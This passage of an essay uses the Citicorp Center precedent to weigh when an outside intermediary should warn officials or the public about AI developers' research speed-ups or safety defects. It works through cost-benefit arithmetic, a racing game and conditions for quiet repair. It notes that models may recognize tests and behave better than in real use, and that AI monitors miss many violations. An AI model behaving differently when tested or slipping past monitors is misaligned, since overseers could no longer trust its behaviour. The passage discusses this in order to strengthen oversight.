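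An intermediary that looked only a few weeks ahead could keep delaying the warning indefinitely. A three-week delay gives up an expected benefit of about $140 million, far less than the $1 billion the warning would cost, so the delay seems justified. But the developer could ask for another three weeks 17 times in a year. Each request would seem reasonable, although the benefit lost over the whole year would exceed the cost of the warning by more than $1 billion.

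The error is to assume that each delay avoids the downsides of the warning. If the intermediary will have to warn people eventually, waiting only postpones those downsides and loses some of the benefit. Delay makes sense only if there is a good chance that a repair will make the warning unnecessary. There was at Citicorp, because every finished joint reduced the risk and the welders would soon finish them all. Boeing's software fix for the 737 MAX was due within six months but took two years, and the developer in this case has given no date.

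The intermediary could also tell a government in confidence. Suppose this would do only $100 million of harm and achieve four fifths of the benefit of a public warning, because officials have most of the power to act. It would then be worth doing once the interim risk passed 0.125 percent, which takes 19 days. Telling the public as well would add the remaining fifth of the benefit, and on these figures would be worth the extra harm only once the risk reached 4.5 percent.

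That is a strong argument for telling officials early, but it fails if they don't act on the information. New York's officials learned the truth about the tower and then repeated the bank's story. The rule also leaves out people's claim to be told about a large risk to themselves.

### The same speed-up at several rivals

If four competing developers each run the same constant monthly risk, their combined risk reaches 9.2 percent in a year and passes the 1 percent threshold in about 38 days. Persuading one of them to slow down would remove at most a quarter of that risk. It might remove less, because the developer most willing to listen is probably the most careful, and its customers might move to the others.

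Suppose two rival developers would each gain 10 if both held back and 6 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 12 and the other would gain 4. Each would gain more by racing whether or not the other raced, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. A private conversation with one of them would not change these numbers. A law that imposed a penalty of 5 for racing would reduce the 12 to 7 and the 6 to 1, and then each would gain more by holding back.

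Warning a government matters most in this case. This case is also the closest to the real situation in December 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of their research.

The fear of spurring rivals also has the most force here. Suppose a public warning raised the total risk over the year by a tenth, because developers and governments hurried to keep up, and the response averted a tenth of the harm. The expected harm would fall only from $91.6 billion to $90.7 billion, a gain slightly smaller than the warning's cost. If the risk rose by the same amount but governments restrained all four developers and averted 30 percent of the harm, the gain would be about $21 billion. A public warning is therefore a gamble unless somebody is ready to act on it.

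The developers could try to agree quietly to slow down, with the intermediary checking that they did. If it had access to all four, it could tell whether each was keeping the agreement without showing any of them the others' data. This is a good idea, and Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare tools for verifying such agreements. But competition law often restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, so the developers would probably need a government's approval, and officials would then have to know about the danger.

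### When quiet repair could be defended

An intermediary could defend a quiet repair that met six conditions. The safeguard defect could meet all six, but the speed-ups would probably fail at least the first.

#### A remedy that others can check

In 1978 anyone who opened a wall could see whether a plate covered the joint, and the city had a trusted inspector certify the welders. Outsiders could check the repaired filter nearly as easily by sending it the requests that used to get through. Checking that a developer has control of the AI systems that do its research is much harder because a model, unlike steel, may recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use.

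Using one model to monitor another does not yet solve this. ai-monitor reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of known violations by another model, and 51 percent when it could also read that model's written reasoning. People at Anthropic read only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that an automated monitor flags.

#### A deadline

Nobody set a deadline at Citicorp. Hurricane season made the repairs urgent, and the welders would have met a 90-day limit anyway. An open-ended AI speed-up has no similar event to make action urgent, so the intermediary should set a deadline before it tells the developer what it has found, and say what will happen if the deadline passes. Otherwise the developer will repeatedly ask for three more weeks, each time with a reasonable case.

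#### Someone with power to act for the public

LeMessurier briefed city officials who could have closed the tower, but only after Citibank had issued its press release.

The United Kingdom moved faster in 2026. On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about how AI companies were using AI to build its successors, and his office published the letter the next day. Burnham also sent the *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) to the MPs who chair Parliament's main committees. The same day, he said that AI could improve faster than people can keep it under control (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can*, 2026).

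That is a much better model than the briefing in Robertson's office, but Burnham has less power over American developers than New York's building commissioner had over Citicorp Center. Existing laws may not help much. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or do not specify what companies must measure. An intermediary may therefore have to tell more than one government, including the American one.

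#### No false reassurance

Citibank announced that there was "no danger", and the engineers and officials who knew this was false did not correct it. Anthropic's public claim in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's speed was far more accurate. Even so, according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". An intermediary's agreement with a developer should let the intermediary correct any public statement that its evidence contradicts, because its silence can otherwise make the developer's reassurance more convincing.

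#### Independent review

Robertson, who was working for the bank, partially reviewed LeMessurier's calculation, but no review was published until the NIST study four decades later. Developers' own analyses of acceleration also need checking. In May 2026 METR judged that a report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report did not account for how much research could speed up before AI had automated all of it. The intermediary can also make mistakes, so at least one other group should see the same data before anyone decides to stay quiet.

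#### Publication afterward

The public learned about the tower sixteen and a half years late, and only by chance. An intermediary should agree on a publication date with the developer at the start, when the developer most wants its cooperation. For the filter, that could be a month after the fix. A speed-up may never end, so its publication should be set for a specific calendar date.

These conditions are more lenient than the ruling in Case 98-9, in which the NSPE's ethics board condemned two engineers solely for staying silent. The conditions allow an intermediary to keep quiet when an announcement would increase the danger. The board did not have to consider that possibility, because only wind threatened its hypothetical building, as was true of Citicorp Center.

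### What an intermediary could say in public

An intermediary can disclose a good deal without revealing a developer's data, as METR has done more than once. In March, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, then published its opinion of the company's argument and of the redactions in the public version. Its acceleration report in November gave a number, a range and a list of the subjects METR could not discuss.

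An intermediary with less freedom could still publish something like this:

> We have examined non-public data from more than one AI developer. At least one developer is probably improving its models 1.5 to 3 times as fast as it did two years ago, and we think AI is the main cause. We have not seen a remedy whose success we could check. We briefed the responsible officials on March 3 and will report again by June 1, whatever we find.

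The statement contains no names, research methods or chip quantities. Readers learn from it how sure the intermediary is and who is responsible for acting, and journalists and lawmakers get a date on which to ask questions.

When there are only a few developers, industry totals or averages protect them less than they seem to, and ranges are safer. If two developers have an average speed-up of 1.8, the one with a figure of 1.5 can work out that its rival's is 2.1. With five developers, it would learn only that the other four average about 1.9.

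The intermediary could also use facts that are already public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that outside groups estimate some indicators from public sources, starting with the number of researchers at each company and how it uses its computing power. Anthropic's 26 percent and OpenAI's six days of agent work would be enough for a serious warning. But an intermediary should be careful about selecting public facts to hint at a secret it has promised to keep, because the developer would reasonably see that as a breach.

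Regular reports would help keep any single statement from causing alarm. An intermediary that spoke only in emergencies would attract as much attention as the meeting in Robertson's office did in 1978. If it published every three months in the same format, people could compare each report with the last and would notice if a developer blocked one.
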